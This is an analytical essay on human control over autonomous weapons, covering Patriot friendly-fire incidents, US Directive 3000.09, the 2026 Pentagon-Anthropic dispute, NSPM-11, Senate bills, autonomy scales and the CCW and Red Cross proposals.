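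Hawley accepts this argument despite Patriot's failures. He thinks a large, simultaneous ballistic missile attack clearly requires a high level of automation, and that operators who intervene too much can be overwhelmed. The Defense Science Board also considered Patriot's largely automatic design necessary for heavy missile attacks, although it recommended more operator control in the conditions of 2003.

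Too much human control also created a risk in Iraq. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force allowed Patriot units to fire only with its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. According to Hawley, ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get authorisation, so the decision effectively removed Patriot from combat. Fortunately, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that needed intercepting.

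The argument also depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) suggest that failing to launch a Patriot could cause thousands of deaths, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would cause fewer than ten. Suppose that a missile would kill $M$ people if nobody intercepted it, that shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill $F$, and that the interceptor always works. Firing then saves lives on average if the probability that the object really is a missile exceeds

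$$p^* = \frac{F}{F + M}$$

If a missile would kill 1,000 people and a mistaken shot would kill 10, the threshold for firing is about 1 per cent, so a commander would want to fire on almost any alarm. If the missile threatens ten people and the aircraft carries two, the threshold is about 17 per cent. In the imagined Patriot case, nine of 50 alarms are real missiles, so an alarm would be right 18 per cent of the time, just above that threshold. A quick check that made the object look slightly less like a missile would then justify holding fire.

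So the speed argument is strongest for a raid on a ship at sea with no friendly aircraft nearby, and weakest for a single contact in crowded airspace. It also supports automatic fire against missiles much better than automatic fire against people, who rarely pose a threat as urgent as a missile that could sink a ship within 29 seconds. A government that uses the speed argument to defend a swarm sent to search for vehicles would need to explain what would be lost if the drones waited for approval.

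Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, propose that the form of human control should depend on how much time is available. They work for a company that designs systems for human operators. They favour "management by consent", in which the machine acts only if a person actively agrees, over "management by exception", in which it proceeds unless someone objects, except when there is almost no time to respond, as with hypersonic weapons. They also want automation to warn its supervisor as conditions get worse, instead of compensating silently until it suddenly fails.

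This seems sensible, but somebody has to know which arrangement is in force. If Hawley's account of the F/A-18 is right, the officer gave a fatal order that would have been safe in the other mode. A console could reduce this risk by displaying the mode prominently and requiring confirmation before an order that would release a missile. The confirmation would take a second or two, which is acceptable against a single suspected missile but perhaps not during a raid.

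Some of the most useful human decisions come before there is anything to veto. A captain can restrict automatic fire to a particular direction, or to objects moving faster than any friendly aircraft in the area. The British inquiry thought the Army should have programmed Patriot with much narrower criteria, based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's descent might then not have matched them, in which case the Patriot crew wouldn't have had to recognise a friendly jet within a minute.

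## The loop in United States policy

United States policy, set out in Directive 3000.09, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a human in the loop. For example, a captain who limits automatic fire to objects faster than any friendly aircraft has exercised the kind of judgment the policy accepts, even without approving or vetoing any individual shot.

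### What counts as appropriate

The standard applies to every weapon the directive covers, whether semi-autonomous or autonomous. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term. According to that paper, no single level of judgment suits every context, and the right level can differ even between functions of the same weapon.

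"Human judgment" is a broad term for human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and it doesn't require manual control. Someone has to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate by itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) states that the requirement does not mean a human is in the loop.

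Suppose an officer studies a stretch of desert, concludes that the only radars there belong to the enemy, and launches a Harpy-like drone to search it for an hour. That could well be appropriate judgment. Launching the same drone near a civilian airport without checking for other radars probably wouldn't be. The human is out of the loop in both cases, so the standard captures a difference that the loop model misses. But outsiders can't easily tell when a military has breached the standard. If the Department decided that one operator for fifty drones was appropriate, the text wouldn't clearly contradict that decision.

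The U.S. Department of Defense directive also includes some more specific requirements. Controls must be readily understandable to trained operators, show which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, and give clear feedback on the system's status. A console that met these requirements might have helped the Patriot officer who, in Hawley's account, did not realise that the batteries were in automatic mode.

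### Which weapons need senior approval

A weapon's loop position most directly affects how many officials must approve it. All weapons under the directive go through testing and a legal review. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The first approval comes from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. A working group that includes lawyers and testing officials advises the officials who give approval.

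Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode don't need this approval. Neither do operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they select only "materiel" targets (equipment, not people). The 2023 directive added a similar exemption for supervised weapons that protect deployed drones and uncrewed vessels. The Department also exempts autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which presumably include some jammers.

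The table applies these rules to some imaginary weapons.

| Weapon | Human's position | Senior approval needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that can attack only targets its operator has selected | In | No |
| The same drone, with an added mode for selecting its own targets | Depends on the mode in use | Yes |
| Ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles while a sailor can stop it | On | No |
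| The same gun, designed to work without a supervisor | Out | Yes |
| Supervised gun that fires automatically at people approaching a base | On | Yes, because it targets people |
| Supervised swarm that searches for enemy tanks | On | Yes, because it isn't defending a base, vehicle or vessel |
| Jammer that selects enemy radios with nobody supervising | Out | No, if it counts as non-lethal and non-kinetic |
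| Landmine | Out | No, because the directive doesn't cover mines |

The two ship's guns differ only in whether a sailor can stop them, so in this case the sailor's position in the loop alone determines whether the developers need the extra approvals. In other cases, the target and the purpose also matter.

This arrangement gives developers a reason to keep a human in the loop, or at least on it. But the exemption for supervised defence doesn't set a minimum time for a veto. A gun could qualify because its design lets a sailor halt it before it causes unacceptable damage, even if the sailor has only a few seconds in a real attack. Exempting it may still be sensible, since the case for automatic fire is strongest when a ship is defending itself against missiles.

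The Department has tried to prevent unreviewed changes to weapons, or to how they are used, after they enter service. If engineers add an autonomous mode to an existing weapon, or substantially change the algorithms or intended targets of an approved one, the weapon needs approval again. Commanders need specific approval to use an exempt weapon in a way the exemption doesn't cover. Developers also have to document why they think a weapon is exempt, once before formal development and again before fielding.

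The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for "urgent military need". According to the Congressional Research Service, a law for fiscal year 2026 requires the Department to notify Congress of any waiver. An earlier law gives the Department 30 days to notify the defence committees when it changes the directive. But the Department does not need permission from Congress to make changes, because the directive is its own policy.

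### Whether the review has stopped anything

Weapons subject to the review are not banned and can go ahead if they pass it. When the Department reissued the directive in January 2023, Michael Horowitz, whose office rewrote it, told Breaking Defense that it did not prohibit the development of any particular weapon. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, describes how widely people had misunderstood this. Human Rights Watch had called the 2012 version a moratorium, and some leaders inside the Department had treated the review as a bureaucratic barrier to developing autonomous weapons at all.

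For about a decade, nobody seems to have completed the review. FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*, published before the 2023 update, reports that Horowitz confirmed no part of the Department had yet triggered the full process. Perhaps nobody was building a weapon that needed it, or perhaps some developers avoided autonomous modes to escape the review, as the misunderstanding Kahn describes suggests.

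Since then, little information has become public. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had been or would be reviewed. The Department was still disclosing little in June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Congress may know more, because it requires an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons through 2029.

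### "Always in the loop"

Directive 3000.09 does not require the military to keep an operator in the loop when it uses autonomous capabilities, and it sets out a procedure for approving weapons that attack without a human's approval. Officials often describe the policy as stricter than it is. In June 2026 a Defense Department official told NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that according to the directive the military has always kept an operator in the loop when using such capabilities.

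The same official also said, more carefully, that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". That could be true if the critical decision is to launch the weapon, which would put the human in Horowitz's operational loop but perhaps not in the tactical one. The directive does not require that a person approve every target.

Some military leaders haven't wanted to make that promise either. In 2020, General O'Shaughnessy complained that in some systems the human *is* the loop, and called for a move to having humans "on the loop". The directive already allowed this, though systems that weren't exempt needed senior approval.

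### The January memorandum and Anthropic

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum meant to make the US military an "AI-first" force. It told the Department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Liang (*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026) thought the memorandum implied that the Department would reassess its earlier restraints.

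Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) went further, saying the memorandum "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate levels of human judgment. If this means the Department repealed the rule, the evidence is against it. The Congressional Research Service still described the requirement as current policy in March and April, as did Liang in the summer. The memorandum may have omitted the standard or given it less weight, which could influence the officials who apply it, but the directive stayed in force.

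The "any lawful use" rule soon led to a dispute with Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude. In July 2025 the Department had awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic was reportedly willing to adapt its usage policies for the Pentagon but refused to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence but objected that current frontier models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them.

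Accounts differ on how much human control Anthropic wanted over autonomous weapons. According to Human Rights Watch, the company set its limit at weapons that select and engage targets with no human involvement. Anthropic could accept a supervised swarm under that rule. But according to a Bloomberg News report carried by NDTV, the company insisted that humans should make the final decision to use force. That comes close to requiring a human in the loop and would rule out the supervised swarm.

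On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed the Department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and to bar defence contractors from working with it, allowing up to six months for the transition. OpenAI soon signed an agreement that allowed any lawful use, according to Human Rights Watch.

Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts on 9 March. A district court in California issued a preliminary injunction in its favour on 26 March. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the measures, a decision the Congressional Research Service describes as undoing the injunction. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026) reports that by late October Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear its challenge. Companies usually take that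 step after a smaller panel of judges has ruled against them.

The Pentagon reasonably argues that elected leaders and commanders, not a supplier, should decide how the military fights. Officials also say that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for lawful use. A supplier that could withdraw its software during a war would be a danger to the troops using it.

Anthropic's best argument is that "any lawful use" is a weak limit on autonomous weapons. US policy doesn't prohibit weapons with a human out of the loop, and Congress has not passed a law on how reliable an AI model must be. An autonomous weapon containing Claude would probably need senior approval, but Anthropic would have to trust officials to notice a weakness that its own engineers might understand better. But the disagreement was about a future use. As of April, the Department was not publicly known to have put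 Claude or any other frontier model inside an autonomous weapon.

### The April targeting doctrine

In April the military revised its doctrine on joint targeting, which sets out how the armed forces decide what to attack. The Department hasn't published the unclassified document, and the latest public version dates from 2018. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes the expected move to AI that initiates actions. According to Bloomberg News, which reviewed the document, the chapter also suggests that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

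If "initiates actions" means that AI starts an attack and a human can only stop it, the doctrine describes a move from in the loop to on the loop. Completely autonomous systems could go further and leave the human out of the loop. But the doctrine doesn't authorise either. A weapon of either kind would still need approval under Directive 3000.09 unless it was exempt, so the chapter is better evidence of what planners expect than of what the military is now allowed to do.

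The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix on past problems with automation states that automation "is not a replacement for human thinking". The doctrine says that relying exclusively on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, which call for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but NDTV reports that the doctrine doesn't provide them.

### NSPM-11 and the overdue revision

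On 5 June Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Department to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and then review it every year. The memorandum also calls for faster adoption of AI and for removing unnecessary barriers to its deployment. CSIS connects the annual reviews to the pace of AI development. The directive had previously gone a decade between major revisions.

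NSPM-11 doesn't mention a loop or "appropriate levels of human judgment". It requires an update that respects the chain of command and is consistent with the memorandum's general policy, which includes making AI systems controllable. Controllability means being able to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system and take corrective action as needed". This resembles the on-the-loop position but is looser. A commander who learned of a mistaken strike from a drone's log and then reprogrammed the drone would arguably have monitored an outcome and taken corrective action, even though nobody could have stopped the strike.

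The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on. With limited exceptions, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate its policies. These terms would make it harder for another company to refuse a particular use of its AI, as Anthropic did.

A week later Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth how the update would prevent friendly fire and harm to civilians. Gallego (2026) worried that the 90-day deadline left too little time for analysis, and that an adversary might deliberately trigger accidents with hastily fielded weapons to make allies restrict US bases. His questions covered targeting recommendations from decision-support systems as well as autonomous weapons. Horowitz was less concerned, and told NOTUS that he trusted the military to prioritise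 reliability and that the current directive was written to adapt to new technology.

The Department does not appear to have published a revised directive by 5 December 2026, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 version remains the latest public statement of the policy. The Department may have missed the deadline or issued the update without releasing it. NSPM-11 also ordered a classified annex, which could contain rules that the public won't see.

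The Department has continued to expand its use of autonomous weapons. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the services' scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials want the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

The number of staff who are supposed to help developers use AI responsibly has not grown to match. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten of the Department's more than 300 AI projects. The ten included weapons and tools for tasks such as processing surveillance. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four officials said their project's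 requirements were not aligned with the Department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment. The division that helps to teach the principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts.

Ten projects are too few to represent the Department, and some were at an early stage. The findings still matter for Directive 3000.09, because the 2023 version requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the Department's responsible AI strategy. A revised directive could keep that requirement unchanged and still have little effect if hardly anyone is available to help developers meet it.

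### The Senate committee's bill

Congress could put the human-judgment standard into law, which the Department could not change alone. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence authorization bill for fiscal year 2027. The draft would require the Department to ensure that personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment, and to design and use weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

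According to Liang, the draft also spells out what the weapons must have:

- supervision by human operators, with adequate monitoring data
- a way to intervene or terminate, and fail-safe mechanisms for manual control
- records of the data and logic behind target selection

The bill comes much closer than the directive to requiring a human on the loop, but it still doesn't require anyone to approve a target. NOTUS found that the bill fell short of detailing what human judgment would look like, which is a fair criticism regarding the quality of that judgment. For example, a supervisor with a stop button and 3 seconds to use it might satisfy the requirement for a way to intervene.

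The committee largely followed the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, had introduced two days earlier. The Republican majority accepted the language. The bill divides "appropriate levels of human judgment" for autonomous weapons into two levels, based on the risk that a failure of the weapon would pose to human life or safety. Level 1 covers little or no risk, and level 2 covers moderate to high risk. The definitions don't specify what a person has to know or do at either level.

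The Coons-Reed bill would also allow some weapons that nobody continuously monitors. The defense secretary would first have to complete a review and find the weapon safer and more reliable for its intended use than verified alternatives under continuous human supervision. The secretary would then notify the congressional defense committees, and any one of them could block the exemption by objecting within 30 days. If tests found that a supervised gun shot down 3 friendly drones in 1,000 engagements and an unsupervised one shot down 1, the secretary could use that result to argue for removing the supervisor. The bill thus treats human oversight as the normal way to prevent mistakes, but one that a better machine could replace. People who object on principle to machines deciding whom to kill would oppose the exemption even if the machine made fewer mistakes.

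The Coons-Reed bill would also exempt supervised weapons that intercept sudden or massed attacks, if they fire only at equipment. The directive exempts much the same weapons from senior review, but it still requires exempt weapons to allow appropriate human judgment. The bill would release exempt weapons from both the review and its general requirement for human judgment, although a separate clause would still forbid autonomous weapons to use lethal force without such judgment.

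The bill would extend the review to "artificial intelligence capabilities", which could include software that recommends targets but doesn't fire. That would fill the gap that Michael Meier identified in the Army's TITAN, Prometheus and FIRESTORM programs. However, the bill also exempts autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", so lawyers could dispute whether the review covers such software.

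The House Armed Services Committee approved a less detailed version on 5 June. It requires the Department to update the directive, considering many of the same issues, but gives it more discretion. The two chambers must agree on one text before it can become law. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future in mid-November as uncertain and politically complicated, mainly because of disagreements over total defence spending and Iran. Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle the bill at the same time as defence spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. No final text had been announced by early December.

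Reed may soon have more influence over it. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) says Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee when the new Congress meets in January 2027. If the human-judgment terms fail this year, as chair he would be well placed to try again.

### Nuclear weapons

US policy expressly required a human in the loop for nuclear weapons. President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 in October 2024. A framework issued with it forbade agencies to use AI to remove the human in the loop from actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons.

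NSPM-11 rescinds Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance" without naming the 2024 framework, and its public text never mentions nuclear weapons. The framework very likely counts as associated guidance, and if so, its nuclear rule has lapsed. The classified annex or another policy may preserve the rule, so the repeal wouldn't mean that the government now intends to let AI make nuclear decisions. But the public can no longer rely on the framework for assurance that it won't.

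The Senate committee's draft would ban the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. As law, the ban would be harder to revoke than a presidential framework, but it would cover less. If the president ordered a launch because software had wrongly detected incoming missiles in satellite data, the launch would comply with the ban, since a human made the decision. The 2024 rule also required a human in the loop for the work that informed that decision, which could have given someone a chance to catch the error. Liang notes that the committee left out a proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand to ban AI from the targeting of nuclear weapons.

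## Standards proposed in place of the loop

The Coons-Reed bill has only two levels of human judgment. Engineers have used much finer scales of human involvement since the 1970s. Of the proposed alternatives, these scales are closest to the loop model because they also rank positions, but have more of them. Other proposals drop the ranking and focus on how well informed the human is, what limits the weapon has, or who commands it.

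### Ten levels and five

In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, working at MIT on remotely controlled undersea vehicles, divided the work between a person and a computer into ten levels. Sheridan published the best-known wording in 2000 with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens. In outline, the levels are:

1. The computer gives no help.
2. It offers a complete set of options.
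3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
6. It gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the human.
8. It acts, and informs the human only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the human only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and ignores the human.

In manual mode the Phalanx gun is at level 5, because it recommends firing and a sailor has to press the button. In automatic mode it is at level 6 if the crew gets a warning and has time to order it to hold fire, and at level 7 if the crew first learns of an attack from the noise of the gun. The loop model could put the human on the loop in both automatic cases, since a sailor might still stop the next burst. But only at level 6 does the crew have a chance to stop the gun before it fires on a friendly helicopter.

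Levels 7 to 10 also divide the loop model's "out of the loop" category by what people find out afterwards. A crew that learns of every attack immediately can notice a mistake and switch the gun off before it makes another, while a crew that has to ask may not find out in time.

But a single number doesn't show which parts of a task are automated. The Phalanx searches and tracks by itself in either mode, so a sailor at level 5 controls whether it fires but not the information that decision is based on. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore rated four stages separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. This is more accurate, but a treaty based on it would need four thresholds, and a gun with two modes would have eight ratings. In 2012 the Defense Science Board advised the Pentagon to stop using levels of autonomy, partly because they focused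 attention on the computer rather than on how it works with its operator.

The roboticist Noel Sharkey devised a shorter scale for weapons. *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* uses a slightly modified version. Amoroso and Tamburrini wrote the report for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who want limits on autonomous weapons. The table applies the modified version to a ship's gun.

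| Level | Division of work | A ship's gun at this level | Human's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | A human selects targets and starts any attack | A sailor studies the radar, picks an object and fires | In |
| L2 | A program suggests targets and a human chooses among them | The screen lists five objects and the sailor picks two | In |
| L3 | A program selects a target and a human must approve | The screen marks one object and the sailor presses "fire" | In |
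| L4 | A program selects and attacks, and a human can override it | The gun fires unless the sailor stops it | On |
| L5 | A program selects and attacks with no further human involvement | The gun fires with nobody supervising | Out |

The main improvement is splitting "in the loop" into three levels, which separates an officer who finds targets independently (L1) from one who approves the software's recommendations one by one (L3).

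The scale still doesn't measure the quality of the approval. A reviewer who takes 20 seconds and one who takes ten minutes are both at L3. It also doesn't settle disputes about particular weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini treat Iron Dome, like the Phalanx, as a case for L4, but if Iron Dome's operator has to give the command to fire, as Human Rights Watch described, it belongs at L3. More human control isn't always better either, since a sailor working at L2 with five missiles seconds away might well lose a ship that would have survived at L4.

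### Meaningful human control

The campaign group Article 36 began calling for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks in 2013. The phrase shifts attention from whether a human is present to whether the human's involvement is informed and effective. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for CCW delegates, derive it from two premises:

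- Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control whatsoever.
- A person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without "cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense.

The premise about the button separates this standard from the loop model, under which the person pressing the button is in the loop. The premise applies directly to the 20-second reviews that one Israeli officer described to +972 Magazine.

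Roff and Moyes then list what makes human control stronger. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. Its user should have accurate information about the intended outcome, how the technology works and where it will operate. A person has to start the attack while that information is still relevant, and it has to be possible to intervene in time. People should also know that they will face consequences for what they do or fail to do.

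The 2003 Patriot shootdown of a British Tornado shows how the list works. Under the list, the software's overly broad criteria and the missing link to headquarters both count as faults. Knowing only whether the crew was in or on the loop would reveal neither fault.

Roff and Moyes's requirement for timely intervention is less strict than it sounds, because they accept intervention by "another system, process, or human" and write that "timely" could mean anything from picoseconds to days. An automatic cut-off might therefore qualify when no person could react in time. This is sensible for a ship's gun, but a government could use the same reading to defend a weapon that only another machine can stop.

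Amoroso and Tamburrini begin with the purposes of human control: preventing unlawful harm, keeping someone accountable and leaving decisions about people's lives to a moral agent. They doubt that any single level of control can serve all three for every weapon, so they propose "if-then" rules that set the level, on the modified Sharkey scale, according to the weapon's mission, where it operates and how it works.

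The proposed default is L1 or L2, and states would have to agree on every exception. L3 might be enough for attacks on known objectives that planners have mapped with reasonable certainty. It might also be enough against targets of opportunity in a structured setting, provided a human has confirmed that no civilians are there. L4 might be acceptable for defending sites or vehicles with people in them, but L5 is never acceptable. Loitering, swarming and learned decision-making make a weapon less predictable, so they count in favour of more human control.

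This is much stricter than requiring a human in the loop. By default, an officer could not simply approve a target that the software had selected, but would have to choose from alternatives or find the target without the software's selection. Automation bias is some reason to require this, since choosing among options probably takes more thought than agreeing to one. But choosing from three houses is no safer than approving one if all three are wrongly labelled as headquarters.

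The main objection to meaningful human control is that "meaningful" is as vague as "the loop". Roff and Moyes nearly concede this when they say the word mainly indicates that states still have to define the concept together. They also leave open whether control should apply to a single attack or to the wider situation. Amoroso and Tamburrini partly credit the phrase's success to its "constructive ambiguity", which let states that disagreed about autonomy still discuss control. DiNapoli objects that the loop model sets no threshold for the quality of human involvement. The same objection applies to meaningful human control, because Roff and Moyes's list does not specify how much information is enough.

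Defenders of meaningful human control can reply that the laws of war already depend on vague standards. Military lawyers apply proportionality daily, even though it has no numerical threshold. That is a fair point, but lawyers have had decades of argument and practice with proportionality. Once officials define the loop as the choice of one target, most cases have a yes-or-no answer, but that answer leaves out much of what matters. Meaningful human control covers more of it, though with more room to argue about the answer.

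### Limits set before launch

A commander can also control a weapon by restricting what it may attack, where, for how long and how many times. These limits rarely change whether the human is classed as in, on or out of the loop, but they can affect the risk to civilians more than an operator's hurried veto does.

Suppose an armed drone searches for enemy lorries with nobody able to intervene. It examines every lorry once and mistakes a share $q$ of the civilian ones for military ones. If the search area is $A$ square kilometres, with $d$ civilian lorries per square kilometre at the start and $r$ more arriving in each square kilometre every hour, then over $T$ hours the expected number of mistaken attacks is

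$$M = qA(d + rT)$$

With the human out of the loop in every case, the expected number of mistakes still depends on the area and duration of the search. If the drone's error rate is one in 1,000, and each square kilometre has two civilian lorries at the start and three more arriving each hour, a five-hour search of 100 square kilometres would involve 1,700 lorries and 1.7 expected mistakes. A one-hour search of 10 square kilometres would involve 50 lorries and 0.05 expected mistakes, 34 times fewer. If the commander allows only one attack, the drone can't make a second mistake.

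However, commanders can set limits based only on what they know at the time. The limits stay the same if an aid convoy enters the area or an enemy crew tries to surrender, whereas an attentive supervisor might respond. With tighter limits, the drone also finds fewer enemy lorries, so commanders will be tempted to loosen the limits. Outsiders can't see the settings, though investigators could check them afterwards if the drone keeps a reliable record.

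Operational limits on autonomous weapons have been part of the CCW talks for years. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023) describes the expert group's earlier conclusion that states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations. None of the group's drafts gave a figure in hours or square kilometres, and a limit that worked at sea would be far too loose in a city.

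### The Red Cross's proposals

In a working paper for the expert group's last session in August and September 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) recommended prohibiting unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, whether by design or in use. It recommended that other autonomous weapons be allowed to attack only "military objectives by nature".

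Tanks, warships and air-defence radars are military objectives by nature because their ordinary purpose is military. Under the laws of war, other objects can become lawful targets through their location, purpose or use. A house becomes one when an army puts its headquarters there, and stops being one some time after the army leaves. Software may recognise a tank from its shape, but a house's shape doesn't show who is working inside.

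Similar reasoning supports the ban on targeting people, since a machine may fail to detect that a soldier is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. The ban would not remove this problem, because a tank's crew may also be trying to surrender. Nor would it fully satisfy people who think a machine should never decide to kill, since a weapon that destroys a tank usually kills whoever is inside. It would, however, remove the cases that are likely to be hardest for machines. The drawback is that a country that expects infantry attacks would have to give up sentry guns that fire automatically at people.

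The table compares these proposals with Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules.

| Weapon and use | Human's position | Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules | ICRC proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx firing automatically at missiles, with a sailor watching | On | Probably acceptable, because it defends a crewed ship | Acceptable within limits |
| Sentry gun firing automatically at people, with a guard watching | On | Unclear | Banned, because it targets people |
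| Harpy searching a desert for enemy radars for an hour | Out | Unacceptable | Possibly acceptable within limits |
| Drone searching a district for propane tanks | Out | Unacceptable | Unacceptable, because the tanks aren't military by nature |
| Officer approving a strike on a house that software selected | In | Acceptable only under an exception | Not covered, because a human selects the target |

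It is unclear whether Amoroso and Tamburrini's exception for defensive weapons covers the sentry gun, because they define the exception by what the weapon protects. A base full of soldiers would qualify, but a gun that decides to shoot people conflicts with their requirement that a moral agent make such decisions. The Red Cross handles this case better because it considers the target. But its proposals for autonomous weapons wouldn't help the people in the house, who are endangered by a careless approval.

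### Putting command first

Other writers place human control in the commander's authority rather than in the moment of attack. Kate Devitt, an Australian researcher on the ethics of autonomous systems, developed one version of this approach in *Meaningful Human Command*, a chapter first circulated in 2023. Devitt proposes an "advance control directive", in which a commander would authorise an autonomous system's future actions after careful deliberation. Devitt borrows the idea from the advance care directive in medicine, in which patients set out what treatment they would accept if they later became unable to decide. The control directive is meant for operations too fast for a human to follow or too slow for anyone to keep paying attention.

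A ship's directive might permit automatic fire for two hours at objects approaching from the north faster than any airliner, and require the gun to stop after eight engagements. These settings are the same as limits set before launch, but the directive also records who chose them, when and on what information. If the gun hit a friendly jet, investigators could ask whether the commander should have known that friendly jets flew that fast. This fits Miller's argument that commanders can answer for violence they didn't individually authorise.

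One weakness of the medical comparison is that patients decide about their own bodies, while commanders authorise harm to other people, so consent can't make a commander's directive legitimate. A battle can also change in ways the directive doesn't cover, just as an illness can develop in ways the patient never considered. An expiry time would help, as would requiring the weapon to stop when it detects conditions outside the directive. But software that fails to recognise an ambulance may also miss a change in conditions.

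Amoroso and Tamburrini make a related criticism of the Dutch "wider loop", in which commanders exercise control when they plan an attack. They find it largely unhelpful for targets of opportunity, which planners don't know about in advance, and deeply problematic when civilians are present. The criticism is persuasive for a drone that may attack anything resembling an enemy vehicle for half a day. It is less persuasive for a gun directed to fire at missiles approaching one ship for two hours, because the commander knows fairly well what the gun will fire at.

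### Human judgment and control in the CCW draft

The CCW expert group (the GGE on LAWS) drew on most of these ideas but did not refer to the loop. In 2018 its draft guiding principles required only that states retain human *responsibility* for decisions on lethal force. By December 2025 its text required "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that weapons comply with international law. "Context-appropriate" serves the same purpose as "appropriate" in the American directive.

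The December draft was more specific than the directive about how to achieve this. States should:

- operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing legal obligations
- limit the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission settings without human intervention
- make sure someone can deactivate it in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself
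- keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects

Because of the words "and/or", the draft didn't require a human on the loop. A drone that nobody could contact might comply if it switched itself off after an hour. The limit to "military objects" was also looser than the Red Cross's wording, because a house is a military object for as long as the army uses it as a headquarters.

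States disagreed about whether control was already a legal duty. *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, published by Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, explains that the chair had moved the phrase on control from the part restating existing law to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. The move made sense as drafting, but it made it easier for opponents to call control a new demand.

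The United States most openly resisted the term "human control". According to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, the American delegation refused the term in March 2026 and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. A commander who sincerely but wrongly trusted a weapon might meet that standard without being able to limit or stop the weapon. Many delegations rejected the American wording as too weak. Some also argued that human control doesn't appear in existing law. Pakistan replied that the safeguards should be judged by whether they can deal with modern weapons.

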